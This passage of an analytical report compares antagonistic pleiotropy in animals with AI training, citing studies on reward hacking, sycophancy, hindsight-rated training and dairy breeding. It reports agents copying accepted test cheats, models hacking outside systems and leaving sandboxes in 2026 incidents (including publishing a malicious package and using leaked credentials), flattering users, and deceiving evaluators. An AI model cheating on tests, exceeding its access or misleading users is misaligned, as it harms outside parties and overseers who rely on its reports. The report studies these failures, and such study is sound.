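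Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7 per cent of them cheated. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not fully stop agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record (34 per cent) still cheated. In networks of 256 agents where Vaid planted a single cheater, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

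Every OpenAI model in the study and two open-weight models became more likely to cheat after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. But Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

A gene spreads through its carriers' descendants, but agents can copy a cheat from their peers through a shared record. The cheat can spread this way within a few rounds, before anyone has selected one agent over another, and could do so even if it harmed every agent that copied it. In Vaid's experiments, acceptance mattered because it made other agents more willing to copy the code, not because the agent that wrote it left more successors.

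The habit was also short-lived. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. A cheat could become heritable if developers trained a later model on the team's accepted work, but Vaid did not test this.

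Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that found suggestions from other agents on a message board and used them. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

### Did rewards for cheating cause the 2026 incidents?

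Cheating that is rewarded early could later harm real systems. Rogero recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. We can't tell from this whether earlier rewards for cheating had made the models willing to go so far.

That month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. It later found a fourth. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

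Anthropic's September 2026 assessment identifies two faults in the models: recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when this could cause harm, and biased reasoning, in which they explained away evidence that the systems were real.

The assessment does not trace the recklessness to training rewards. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Milder forms appeared in roughly 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes. If the rewards encouraged them, we might expect them to become more common as training continued, but they did not. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models try to leave their sandboxes, or closed test environments, more often than others, but it has not confirmed this. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published at the end of August, had proposed that flawed training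 environments contributed to the incidents, but said they were not the sole cause.

An experiment gives this hypothesis some support. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments that were open to cheating, then tested it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The model attacked in 38 per cent of runs, and the eight production models never did. In a wider set of simulations, the model behaved much better before the extra training than after it.

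Learning to cheat can therefore lead a model to attack outside systems, at least in a simulation. But Mythos 5, which had caused the most serious of Anthropic's real incidents, was one of the production models that never attacked in this test, so the link from test gaming to those incidents is unproven.

Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 offers another explanation. The first version was trained partly on tasks that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of trying to get round it. Anthropic left these tasks out of the second version's training and also penalised that version for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably made Mythos 5 more misaligned.

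This case may be hitchhiking rather than antagonistic pleiotropy, although it looks more like pleiotropy than test gaming does. The company chose a version for its early usability and later discovered a serious problem, but the two versions differed in more than one way. Anthropic no longer thinks that the omitted tasks did much to make the first version lazy, so the other change may have made the second version more usable. If so, the usability and the misalignment had different causes.

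### Applying the five tests to the model

Cheating meets the first condition during training, where it earns reward directly. It's less clear that cheating helps a model get released or adopted. METR deducts the cheating it detects from a model's score, but customers who compare benchmark scores may not know which results came from cheating.

There is better support for the third test, that the early reward and the later harm have a single cause. Jose and Stastny compared exploitable environments with repaired ones, which resembles an experiment that alters one gene. Yudelson and Ivanov's results limit this conclusion to some models and training methods.

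The model's case only partly passes the second test. Wider misconduct can already be present when training ends, so a developer who checks the model on complex tasks as well as in chats could find it before release. The harm to outside systems comes later, but nobody has shown that rewards for cheating caused it.

Under the fourth test, the trait must harm its bearer. Anthropic's incidents directly harmed outsiders, but they also set back the company, which paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. The model line continued with Mythos 5.1, which almost never tried to leave its sandbox in tests where Mythos 5 tried in about 60 per cent of runs. There is no sign so far that the incidents made the line less successful.

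The model's case is weakest on the fifth test. Anthropic's audits missed the problem mainly because the company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. A fault that persists because nobody tested for it is closer to mutation accumulation than to antagonistic pleiotropy. Delay may have played a part, since the runs behind the incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours and a short test could have ended before the trouble began. But when Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking during Mythos Preview's training in February 2026, it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

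## What happens when selection looks at later results?

Williams predicted that breeding animals for longer life would reduce their vigour in youth. This prediction helps to distinguish antagonistic pleiotropy from mutation accumulation. If experimenters let only old animals breed, selection acts on late performance. Late-life decline should then ease under either theory, but the young should do worse only under antagonistic pleiotropy. A developer could run a similar test by choosing between models based on results that arrive months after release. If a trait such as flattery both earns early rewards and causes later harm, the chosen models should do less harm later but please people less at first.

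### Flies bred from old parents

Two teams published this experiment back to back in 1984, both using the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Rose (1984), in *Laboratory Evolution of Postponed Senescence in Drosophila Melanogaster*, started with a laboratory population that bred at four days old. *Life Span Extension of Drosophila melanogaster* (Harshman, 2003) reports that Rose bred the first selected generation from parents aged 28 days and the next two from parents aged 35 days, then gradually raised the age to 70 days. Rose selected five lines this way and kept five control lines breeding young. A fly in the selected lines left offspring only if it was still alive and fertile at the required age.

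The other team, led by Leo Luckinbill, raised the breeding age from 28 to 58 days. Rose's selection ran for 15 generations and Luckinbill's for 16, according to *Genetic, Environmental, and Stochastic Components of Lifespan Variability* (Bylino, Ogienko and colleagues, 2024). Harshman puts the gain in lifespan across the two experiments at 50 to 100 per cent, and Luckinbill's flies nearly doubled their lifespan.

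Luckinbill's long-lived flies also laid their eggs later, with a second peak that the short-lived lines didn't have. Harshman reports that Rose's selected females laid fewer eggs in youth than the controls, but Bylino and colleagues write that Rose found no such drop. Later work on the same lines supports Harshman. The selected females had ovaries half the size of the controls', their eggs matured later, and even virgins laid fewer eggs early in life.

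Harshman compared six experiments that had lengthened flies' lives. In five of them, the long-lived flies laid fewer eggs when young. In one of those five, the experimenters exposed some lines to a high rate of random death and others to a low rate, instead of choosing the breeders by age. According to Austad and Hoffman, after 60 generations the flies with the high death rate matured earlier and lived shorter lives, as we would expect from Medawar's test-tube argument.

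Fabian, Garschall and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of longevity improves immunity in Drosophila*, studied Luckinbill's lines after more than 35 years and at least 144 generations. The selected flies lived about 40 to 50 per cent longer than the controls and still laid fewer eggs early in life.

### When the early loss disappears

Rose's long-lived flies at first laid fewer eggs early in life than the controls, but over about ten years of selection they caught up and then overtook them, at least in some laboratory conditions. The two groups had lived under slightly different regimes and had probably adapted to them, so the trade-off appeared in some test conditions and not in others.

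Linda Partridge and Kevin Fowler's experiment, the exception among Harshman's six, also produced long-lived flies that laid as many eggs when young as the short-lived ones. But Austad and Hoffman point out that the larvae of the long-lived flies competed less well for food.

Chippindale (2003) objects to this kind of explanation because biologists can nearly always find a reason to keep believing in the trade-off they predicted when an experiment produces a different one. The paper also questions whether fundamental trade-offs of this sort exist at all. The larval result is more than an excuse, because Partridge and Fowler measured the disadvantage.

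The breeding experiments also leave open whether the same genes cause both long life and low early fertility. When Fabian and colleagues sequenced Luckinbill's flies, they found strong differences between selected and control lines in 868 genes, some of which may have changed only because they were near genes under selection. Only 20 of the 868 also stood out in two similar experiments, one of them Rose's. The two traits changed together in these flies, but with so many genes involved, some may have affected only one trait.

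### Running out of energy, or failing to switch off

Whether selection for later results must lower early performance depends on why the two are linked. In *Evolution of ageing as a tangle of trade-offs* (2019), Maklakov and Chapman distinguish trade-offs over energy from trade-offs over function. In Kirkwood's disposable soma theory, reproduction competes with repair for energy. For example, collared flycatchers on the Swedish island of Gotland laid smaller clutches in later years after researchers added nestlings to their broods.

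In a function trade-off, a process that helps a young animal continues after it stops being useful. Old roundworms keep turning their own gut tissue into yolk when they no longer have eggs to supply, and the gut wastes away. Williams's bone gene is another example.

When researchers suppressed the worm gene *daf-2* from the egg stage, the worms lived longer but produced fewer offspring early in life. Suppressing it only in mature worms extended lifespan just as much without reducing fertility, and their offspring reproduced more than those of untreated worms. The gene's normal activity helps worms grow but harms them as adults, and selection late in life has been too weak to reduce that activity in adults. A screen of 2,700 genes involved in worm development found 64 others that worms need while growing but live longer without as adults.

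Maklakov and Chapman accept that costs could still appear in harsher environments or in later generations. If they don't, the prediction at the start of this section needs a qualification. Early performance has to fall if the late harm can be reduced only by weakening the gene throughout life, but not if the gene can be weakened in adults alone. A loss of early performance is therefore evidence that the early benefit and the late harm are linked, but they may be linked even if there is no loss.

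Some AI traits look more like function trade-offs. Guessing is useful in a quiz but dangerous in a medical answer, and a single instruction turned on most of GPT-5-mini's guessing. The model lacked a reliable way to tell when a guess was welcome, rather than a resource comparable to energy.

### Rating the advice after the outcome

The nearest AI counterpart to breeding from old flies is to train a model on ratings that people give after they learn how its advice turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed a version called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which another model simulates the outcome so that no one has to wait for it.

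The main example is a shopping chatbot. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the specifications of the three available models, none of which has 8K. If the chatbot claims that one does, the customer buys it and leaves pleased, but if it admits the truth, the customer leaves with nothing. A rating at the end of the conversation measures what the customer expects to happen, so training on such ratings rewards the chatbot for raising that expectation by lying.

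Liang and colleagues describe the two kinds of feedback as averages of the same quantity, the benefit that the user eventually gets:

immediate rating ≈ average benefit over the outcomes the user expects

hindsight rating ≈ average benefit over the outcomes the simulator produces

The chatbot's answer affects the user's expectations, so it can raise the first average without improving anything. The simulator does not rely on the chatbot's claims about what the product can do. A lie can still persuade the customer to buy the television, but the customer then finds out that it lacks 8K and takes that into account when rating the service.

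To train the chatbots, Liang and colleagues had a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, play both customer and simulator in 10,000 training examples for each of three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. A purchase scored −1 if it failed the customer's requirement, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option's.

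In one set of shopping simulations, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average benefit was −0.71. With hindsight training, satisfaction was 0.41 and benefit was 0.18. The drop in satisfaction is the early loss expected under antagonistic pleiotropy only if the simulated customers gave these ratings before learning the outcome. Benefit was still positive, at 0.12, when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, so the simulator did not have to be very good.

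In a study with 200 human participants, each person shopped with one of two chatbots, rated it, learned whether any purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the item, and the study calculated the regret rate from these choices.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
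| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Hindsight training removed much of the later harm and barely reduced the early reward. The first rating was 0.05 points lower, a gap that could easily be chance with about 100 people in each group, though a true loss of up to about 0.3 points would also fit the data. So this chatbot did not need to mislead people to please them. The first rating also became more informative, since it correlated with actual benefit for the chatbot trained with hindsight but not significantly for the other one.

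However, each participant used only one chatbot. A shopper who could consult both might well prefer the one that promised an 8K television, and in a competitive market that preference would be an early reward. The study used prepared answers and a simple requirement, which made the truth easy to check after the purchase.

Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. Chatbots trained on later results, using only shopping tasks, averaged 0.50 on a set of hallucination tests where higher is better, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. Flattery also fell slightly. On a test of how far a model changes its answers to suit the user's preferences, where lower is better, they scored 0.667, compared with 0.685 before training and 0.700 after training on immediate ratings.

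### A later measure can still reward flattery

Replacing the thumbs-up with a later measure, such as whether users come back, can still favour flattery. OpenAI had such a measure in its test of HH, and the flattering version did better on it. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, the flattering chatbot's lead in making people feel understood grew over time. A developer who compared the versions at the end would therefore have had a stronger reason to choose the flattering one than a developer who compared them earlier.

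Return visits come later than a rating, but they still measure how much people want to use the chatbot. Someone may return because the advice worked, or because they have become dependent on the chatbot. Liang and colleagues' second rating was useful because people gave it after learning a relevant fact, namely whether the television had 8K.

Fly breeders found that it also matters which late-life measure they selected on. In the 1984 experiments, researchers bred from flies that were still fertile at an advanced age, and the lines evolved both longer lives and better late fertility. Other researchers bred from the flies or families that lived longest. According to Bylino and colleagues, the resulting flies also lived longer, but their late fertility did not improve.

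Selection may not need to wait for later results if the measure captures the right thing. For example, a benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers penalises a bad guess immediately. Waiting helps only when the harm depends on something that hasn't happened yet or that the user hasn't discovered yet.

Even a rating given with full knowledge of the outcome can mislead, because flattery can change the standard by which users judge it. Liang and colleagues assume that users' preferences stay fixed, so the customer who wanted 8K before the conversation still wants it afterwards. But the people in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' experiments became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. One of them might lose a friend, look back a year later and still rate the chatbot highly for its support. To detect that harm, a developer would need a measure that doesn't rely on the user's judgment,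 such as whether the two people still speak to each other.

People also learn only about the choice they made. In the human study, those who bought nothing received no further information, so they would not have known to give a lower rating to a chatbot that wrongly talked them out of a good television. Training on such ratings could make chatbots too cautious.

### The price of waiting

Selection on later results is slower because each round has to wait for them. Rose's control flies go through a generation in 14 days and the late-bred lines in 70, so in a year the controls have about 26 rounds of selection and the others about five. AI models can be replaced before their later results are known. OpenAI made GPT-5 its default in August 2025 and had released GPT-5.1 by November, so a six-month study of GPT-5 would have finished after GPT-5.1 came out. At the illustrative replacement rate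 used earlier, 10 per cent a month, nearly half of all models would be replaced before their six-month results came in. A developer that held back each release for those results would also give its competitors six months to win the same customers.

The length of follow-up a rater needs depends on how much the distant future matters. Liang and colleagues' mathematical model multiplies the weight of each successive step by a factor γ, between 0 and 1. Their bound implies that a rater who has seen the outcome N steps ahead misses at most γ^(N+1) of the total that could be at stake. With γ at 0.9, this limit is 31 per cent after 10 steps and 4 per cent after 30. With γ at 0.99, it is still 73 per cent after 30 steps. A short follow-up therefore helps least with slow harms such as dependence, which matter as much in a year as they do today.

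Later signals are also usually noisier. In the human study, ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback had a standard deviation of 0.94 before the outcome and 1.55 after it. Waiting was still worthwhile because the difference between the two chatbots grew from 0.05 points to 1.06. With a subtler harm, the noise could hide the effect. Suppose one version of a model lowers satisfaction by 0.1 points, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1. A developer would need about 1,600 users per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If other events in users' lives double the standard deviation, the developer would need about 6,300. If only 37 per cent can be reached a year later, as in the survey of Character.AI users, the study would have to start with about 17,000 per version. The people the chatbot harmed most may also be among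 those who drop out.

The hardest problem may be working out what caused the harm. A customer can trace a disappointing television to one conversation, but a person whose marriage ends has probably talked to friends, family and several versions of a chatbot, perhaps from different companies. A developer could estimate the average effect of each version by assigning users to versions at random, but only if they stayed with their assigned version for long enough. This would not explain any individual case, and it would leave some users for months with a version that the developer suspected of harming them. Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences partly to avoid exposing real people to them.

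## Does developers' foresight break the analogy?

A developer who predicts that a trait will cause harm later can reject it at the start, which natural selection cannot do. Williams's bone gene spreads because nothing in nature weighs strong bones now against hardened arteries forty years later. If developers routinely make that comparison, antagonistic pleiotropy may explain little about AI.

### Breeding instead of blind evolution

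*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, responds to Hendrycks's argument that competition will make AI systems selfish and power-seeking because they meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the same conditions, yet many breeds became meek because people killed dogs that attacked them or refused to breed from them. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, and the result depends on that.

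By one definition, a population is domesticated when people control its reproduction. AI models fit this definition because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. Engineers use foresight when they design changes they expect to work, instead of waiting for random ones, and again when they choose among the results with a purpose.

This objection is especially strong against a theory about late harms, because a developer can choose how much weight to give a future harm. In the earlier example, selection favoured a trait that added 4 points of adoption and later removed 10, because few models stayed in service long enough for the loss to occur. A developer who predicted the loss and counted it in full would drop the trait.

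Competition does not always stop companies from acting on foresight, either. *The Selfish Machine* points to aviation, which became much safer while airlines fought for customers, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

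Developers understand the insides of their models far less well than aircraft engineers understand wings. Boudry and Friederich accept this, but note that breeders worked for millennia without knowing about DNA, though their experiments sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous because a dormant gene became active again. Boudry and Friederich conclude that such ignorance doesn't make selection blind in the way that favours selfishness. They may well be right, but the poisonous potatoes were still a harmful surprise to breeders who meant well. The analogy with antagonistic pleiotropy requires only that kind of surprise, so the objection could refute Hendrycks's argument without refuting the analogy.

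### What breeders select without meaning to

In *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection*, Charles Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which an expert breeds "with a distinct object in view" to create a new strain, from unconscious selection, which he thought mattered more for his argument. For example, a man who keeps pointers tries to own good dogs and breeds from his best ones. He has no plan to change the breed, but it changes anyway.

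Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance*, explain that when Darwin returned to the subject in 1868, he also used the term "unconscious selection" to cover traits that nobody sought. Breeders who preserve the animals they like also preserve those animals' other traits, which can alter a breed over generations.

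One decision can involve both methodical and unconscious selection. OpenAI methodically chose the HH version of GPT-4o for users' approval and return visits, and unconsciously selected for flattery. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes strong pressure from companies, regulators and customers for models to be obedient and helpful, "even to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". If so, domestication helped to produce flattery, and we can't rely on domestication alone to prevent it.

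### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, a warning about AI that can evolve, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without that control. Boudry agrees with the three researchers that an ecosystem of self-copying AI would be dangerous, but disagrees with them about how close it is and how reassuring the breeder's control should be.

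According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the three researchers think AI differs crucially from livestock because developers breed it for cognitive ability, which could help it escape control, whereas farmers have bred animals for traits that don't affect whether people can control them. In this report's terms, ability would be the early reward and loss of control the late cost, and both would have the same cause.

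Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess computers for strength for decades, and that the computers are no harder to control now that they beat every grandmaster. This shows that a system can become more capable without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only play chess, so the example is weaker evidence about agents that write code and use the internet.

Boudry also quotes an objection from the PNAS paper that companies may select for docility while platforms further down the line select for engagement. He replies that this is still breeding, by people with bad intentions, and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. This answers the charge that the process is blind evolution. But the comparison also suggests that deliberate breeding can produce traits that are rewarded early and harmful later, since cigarettes attract customers first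 and harm them later, whatever their makers intended.

In July, PNAS published Boudry's commentary *What Does AI Want?* and *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). Boudry grants that developers will probably see only surface behaviour, and that this carries some risk, but says the same was true of nearly all breeding until recently. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures, and that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes this worse.

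A rare fault that was present from the beginning can look like a harm that developed later, because testing can easily miss it. Suppose a model fails badly once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 90 per cent chance of finding no failure, and a developer would need about 30,000 tasks without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times on the first day.

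Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone defines it in measurable terms. The distinction matters less for harms that appear late, because breeders in full control can produce them too, as in the well-documented case of dairy farming.

### How dairy breeders lost fertility and regained it

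Rauw, Kanis and colleagues reviewed more than 100 publications on chickens, turkeys, pigs and dairy cattle in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (1998). Animals bred for high production had more metabolic, reproductive and health problems. The review's explanation, which resembles Kirkwood's disposable soma theory, is that animals devoting more resources to growth or milk have less left for coping with stress and disease.

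The average dairy cow in the United States gave about 2,400 kilograms of milk in 1950 and 8,300 in 2000, because of breeding and better feeding. Meanwhile, cows became harder to get pregnant. *Effect of Protein Nutrition on Ovarian and Uterine Physiology in Dairy Cattle* (Butler, 1998) reported that the share of New York cows conceiving at their first insemination fell from about 65 per cent in 1951 to 40 per cent in 1996.

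The US Department of Agriculture ranks bulls with an economic index, which strongly influences whose semen farmers buy. The table shows how heavily the index weighted each group of traits. "Productive life" is how long a cow stays in the milking herd.

| Year | Milk, fat and protein | Productive life | Daughters' fertility | Other traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1994 | 74% | 20% | 0% | 6% |
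| 2003 | 55% | 11% | 7% | 27% |
| 2010 | 35% | 22% | 11% | 32% |

Fertility did not enter the index until 2003, decades after it began to fall. Breeders had complete control over reproduction and a financial interest in healthy cows, but fertility is hard to select for. Genes account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in how quickly cows become pregnant, so a farmer could easily blame poor fertility on the feed or the weather.

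Genetic merit for fertility then improved, as *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals in US Holstein dairy cattle* (García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues, 2016) shows. From 2009, DNA tests allowed breeders to rank young bulls without waiting years for their daughters' records. The genetic trends for fertility and productive life, which had been close to zero, became clearly favourable, and yield improved faster as well. The average age of the bulls that fathered the next generation of bulls fell from about seven years to about two and a half. Breeders were now selecting on predictions of late results, which largely removed the disadvantage of having to wait for them.

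How much of a benefit breeders must give up to remove a harm depends on how tightly the two are linked. Adams, Sonstegard and colleagues (2016), in *Identification of a nonsense mutation in APAF1*, traced a mutation that reduces fertility to Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a Holstein bull born in 1962 that had more than 16,000 daughters. Embryos with two copies die, and the mutation has caused an estimated 525,000 lost pregnancies. Breeders had valued Chief for his daughters' milk, and the mutation seems to have spread alongside the genes for milk yield without contributing to it. Once breeders could test for the mutation, they reduced the share of carriers from 8 per cent to 2 per cent.

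In *A 660-Kb Deletion with Antagonistic Effects on Fertility and Milk Production*, Kadri, Sahana and colleagues (2014) reported a tighter link in Nordic Red cattle. Embryos that inherit two copies of the deletion die, but cows with one copy give more milk, and 32 per cent of Finnish Red animals carried it. Eliminating the deletion therefore means giving up some milk. This is closer to antagonistic pleiotropy, although the deleted stretch contains four genes, so the two effects may come from different genes.

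For traits that many genes affect, a formula gives the size of the sacrifice. Suppose breeders can measure the genetic merit of each animal perfectly, and that yield and fertility have a genetic correlation of r. If they select for yield while holding fertility constant, yield improves at this fraction of its maximum rate:

√(1 − r²)

When the correlation r between milk yield and fertility is −0.3, a fairly typical value, breeders who correct for it keep 95 per cent of their progress on yield, but they keep only 44 per cent when r is −0.9. A negative correlation can therefore do great damage when nobody monitors it and still be corrected with little loss of progress.

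### Three conditions for foresight to work

The dairy record suggests that control over reproduction is not enough. Foresight prevents a late cost only if the breeder:

1. knows about the cost when choosing;
2. can separate it, at least partly, from the benefit; and
3. will accept whatever early loss remains.

The Chinese developer Moonshot appears to have met all three with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. It expected people to misuse the model for hacking, so it removed cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Moonshot made the model's weights public in November and cannot recall downloaded copies, so it could not have undone the harm later.

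The separation was only partial, because the previous model had scored 33 per cent and the new one is still a far better hacker. Moonshot may also have sacrificed little. Few customers are likely to choose a general model for its hacking skill, and by December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one of Artificial Analysis's indexes, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Moonshot's decision shows that developers can act on foresight, but not what they would do if safety meant losing their main source of customers.

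OpenAI's April 2025 update failed for lack of knowledge, because the testers had doubts, which the company overruled, but had not identified flattery as the problem. The return to the GG version failed because OpenAI, which by then knew about the flattery, was unwilling to accept the early loss.

### When competitors make the early loss too expensive

A developer may predict a harm perfectly and still be unwilling to avoid it unless its rivals do too. Suppose a developer that uses flattery gains 4 points of adoption from a rival that doesn't, but any developer that uses it later loses 3 points. The table shows the total change for one developer.

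| | Rival drops flattery | Rival keeps flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Developer drops flattery | 0 | −4 |
| Developer keeps flattery | +1 | −3 |

Each developer is 1 point better off keeping the trait whatever its rival does, so both keep it and end up 3 points worse off than if both had dropped it. If the later harm were more than 4 points, each would drop the trait without an agreement. Competition is therefore most likely to stop developers from acting on what they foresee when the later harm is real but smaller than the value of the customers at stake.

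Hendrycks expects this kind of pressure to make companies and governments adopt the most effective agents available, even deceptive ones. A public measure like the dairy index may relieve this pressure by making a later harm affect sales early. Once the Department of Agriculture published a fertility figure for every bull, farmers could consider it when buying semen, and a breeder who had given up some yield for fertility could profit at once. Airlines' safety records work similarly, and AA-Omniscience partly does this for confident guessing. This is harder for a harm such as dependence, which no benchmark can measure in a single conversation.

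Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart's view that competition is already improving alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and what people want. Rinehart's evidence is that newer models score better on alignment tests, which is reassuring only if those tests actually measure alignment.

### Do better tests solve it?

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studied what happens when they don't. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for its effect on the model's score in an alignment test and another for its true value to the world. Models with higher scores leave more copies, while true value has no direct effect on reproduction. Eicher calls a belief "deceptive" if it raises the score but has negative true value. The term doesn't imply intent to deceive.

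In the simplest version, with both numbers following a bell curve centred on zero, the initial share of deceptive beliefs depends only on the correlation ρ between them:

share = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

If a test is unrelated to true value (ρ = 0), 25 per cent of all beliefs look beneficial but are harmful. A good test (ρ = 0.8) still leaves 10 per cent.

Eicher then changed the tests during the simulation. One change added questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs. Another gradually strengthened the correlation between score and true value. The combined scenario used both changes and allowed mutation, which replaces some of a model's beliefs at random. The table gives the final difference from a baseline with fixed tests.

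| Scenario | Test score | True value | Share of deceptive beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions aimed at deceptive beliefs | No significant change | −0.060 | Not reported in the text |
| Better detection | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) | −0.044 |
| Both changes, with mutation | No significant change | +0.122 | −0.087 |

Better detection alone made the models less deceptive but lowered their scores, which Eicher describes as an economically destructive choice. A developer must be willing to accept this early loss. Better tests may also have lowered scores in the combined scenario, where the gains from mutation could have hidden the loss. Mutation alone raised scores by 0.150, and the combined scenario scored about 0.156 lower than mutation alone. Eicher didn't test mutation with each change separately, so the simulations can't settle whether better tests lowered scores there.

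The simulations also don't include delayed harm. A harmful belief has the same negative value from the first generation, and it spreads because the test misses it, which is closer to Goodhart's law than to antagonistic pleiotropy. The simulations are therefore evidence about whether a developer can know about a harm, but not about whether a delay makes that more difficult.

### When AI systems design their successors

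Developers' foresight may matter less as AI systems take over the design of new ones. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this as a branching tree of programs. Each program proposes its own successors, which may be very different from it. Humans no longer control the designs, but they still decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and that allocation is the program's fitness.

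In this model, a program's long-term success depends on its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its line of descendants grows per generation:

g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s increases

Z(s) is the total size of the line after s generations. Suppose one line triples in its first generation and then grows by 10 per cent per generation, while another stays level in its first generation and then grows by 20 per cent. The first line is larger for 13 generations, but the second overtakes it in the 14th and eventually makes up almost the whole population. Harris proves that any line whose exponent falls permanently below that of the whole population dies out in this way.

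A trait that first helps its own lineage and then does it lasting harm can therefore succeed only temporarily. In Williams's theory, by contrast, an ageing gene can persist indefinitely because its carriers have already reproduced by the time it harms them. The AI trait's eventual decline offers little reassurance, however, if 13 generations of harm come first, and the decline happens only if the harm reduces the computing power that humans allocate to the lineage.

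Harris also considers the case where fitness is the sum of one part from real capability and one from deceiving the human evaluators. The two parts evolve independently, fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least a fixed minimum chance of producing a copy of itself that will only ever copy itself. Under these assumptions, the population approaches the highest reachable level of both capability and deception. Waiting for later generations doesn't help, because deception keeps earning reward. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgment, which would remove the reward for fooling people but not the reward for exploiting flaws in the tasks.

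In Harris's account, humans still do the selecting. *The Selfish Machine* argues that if AI systems took over that job, they would probably plan their own evolution by explicit criteria, so selection still wouldn't be blind. But they would have to meet the same three conditions, and they would use their foresight to serve their own criteria. For example, an AI evaluator that had learned from human ratings to prefer agreement might rate a successor's flattery as a strength.

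## Does it matter that AI models have no fixed lifespan?

Animals age and die, but a company can run the same model for as long as it keeps the file and pays for the computers. This difference does not by itself make Williams's theory of ageing irrelevant to AI, because Williams did not assume a fixed lifespan, or even that the first carriers of an ageing gene were already ageing. His theory requires only that late effects count for less than early ones, as they do for Medawar's ageless test-tubes.

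The force of selection falls with age "even in immortal populations", as Moorad, Promislow and Silvertown (2019) point out in *Evolutionary ecology of senescence and a reassessment of Williams' 'extrinsic mortality' hypothesis*. If nothing dies, the population keeps growing, so offspring born later make up a smaller share of it.

For AI models, late effects could count for less because developers and customers replace old models with new ones, or because the market is growing.

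### Replacement and growth

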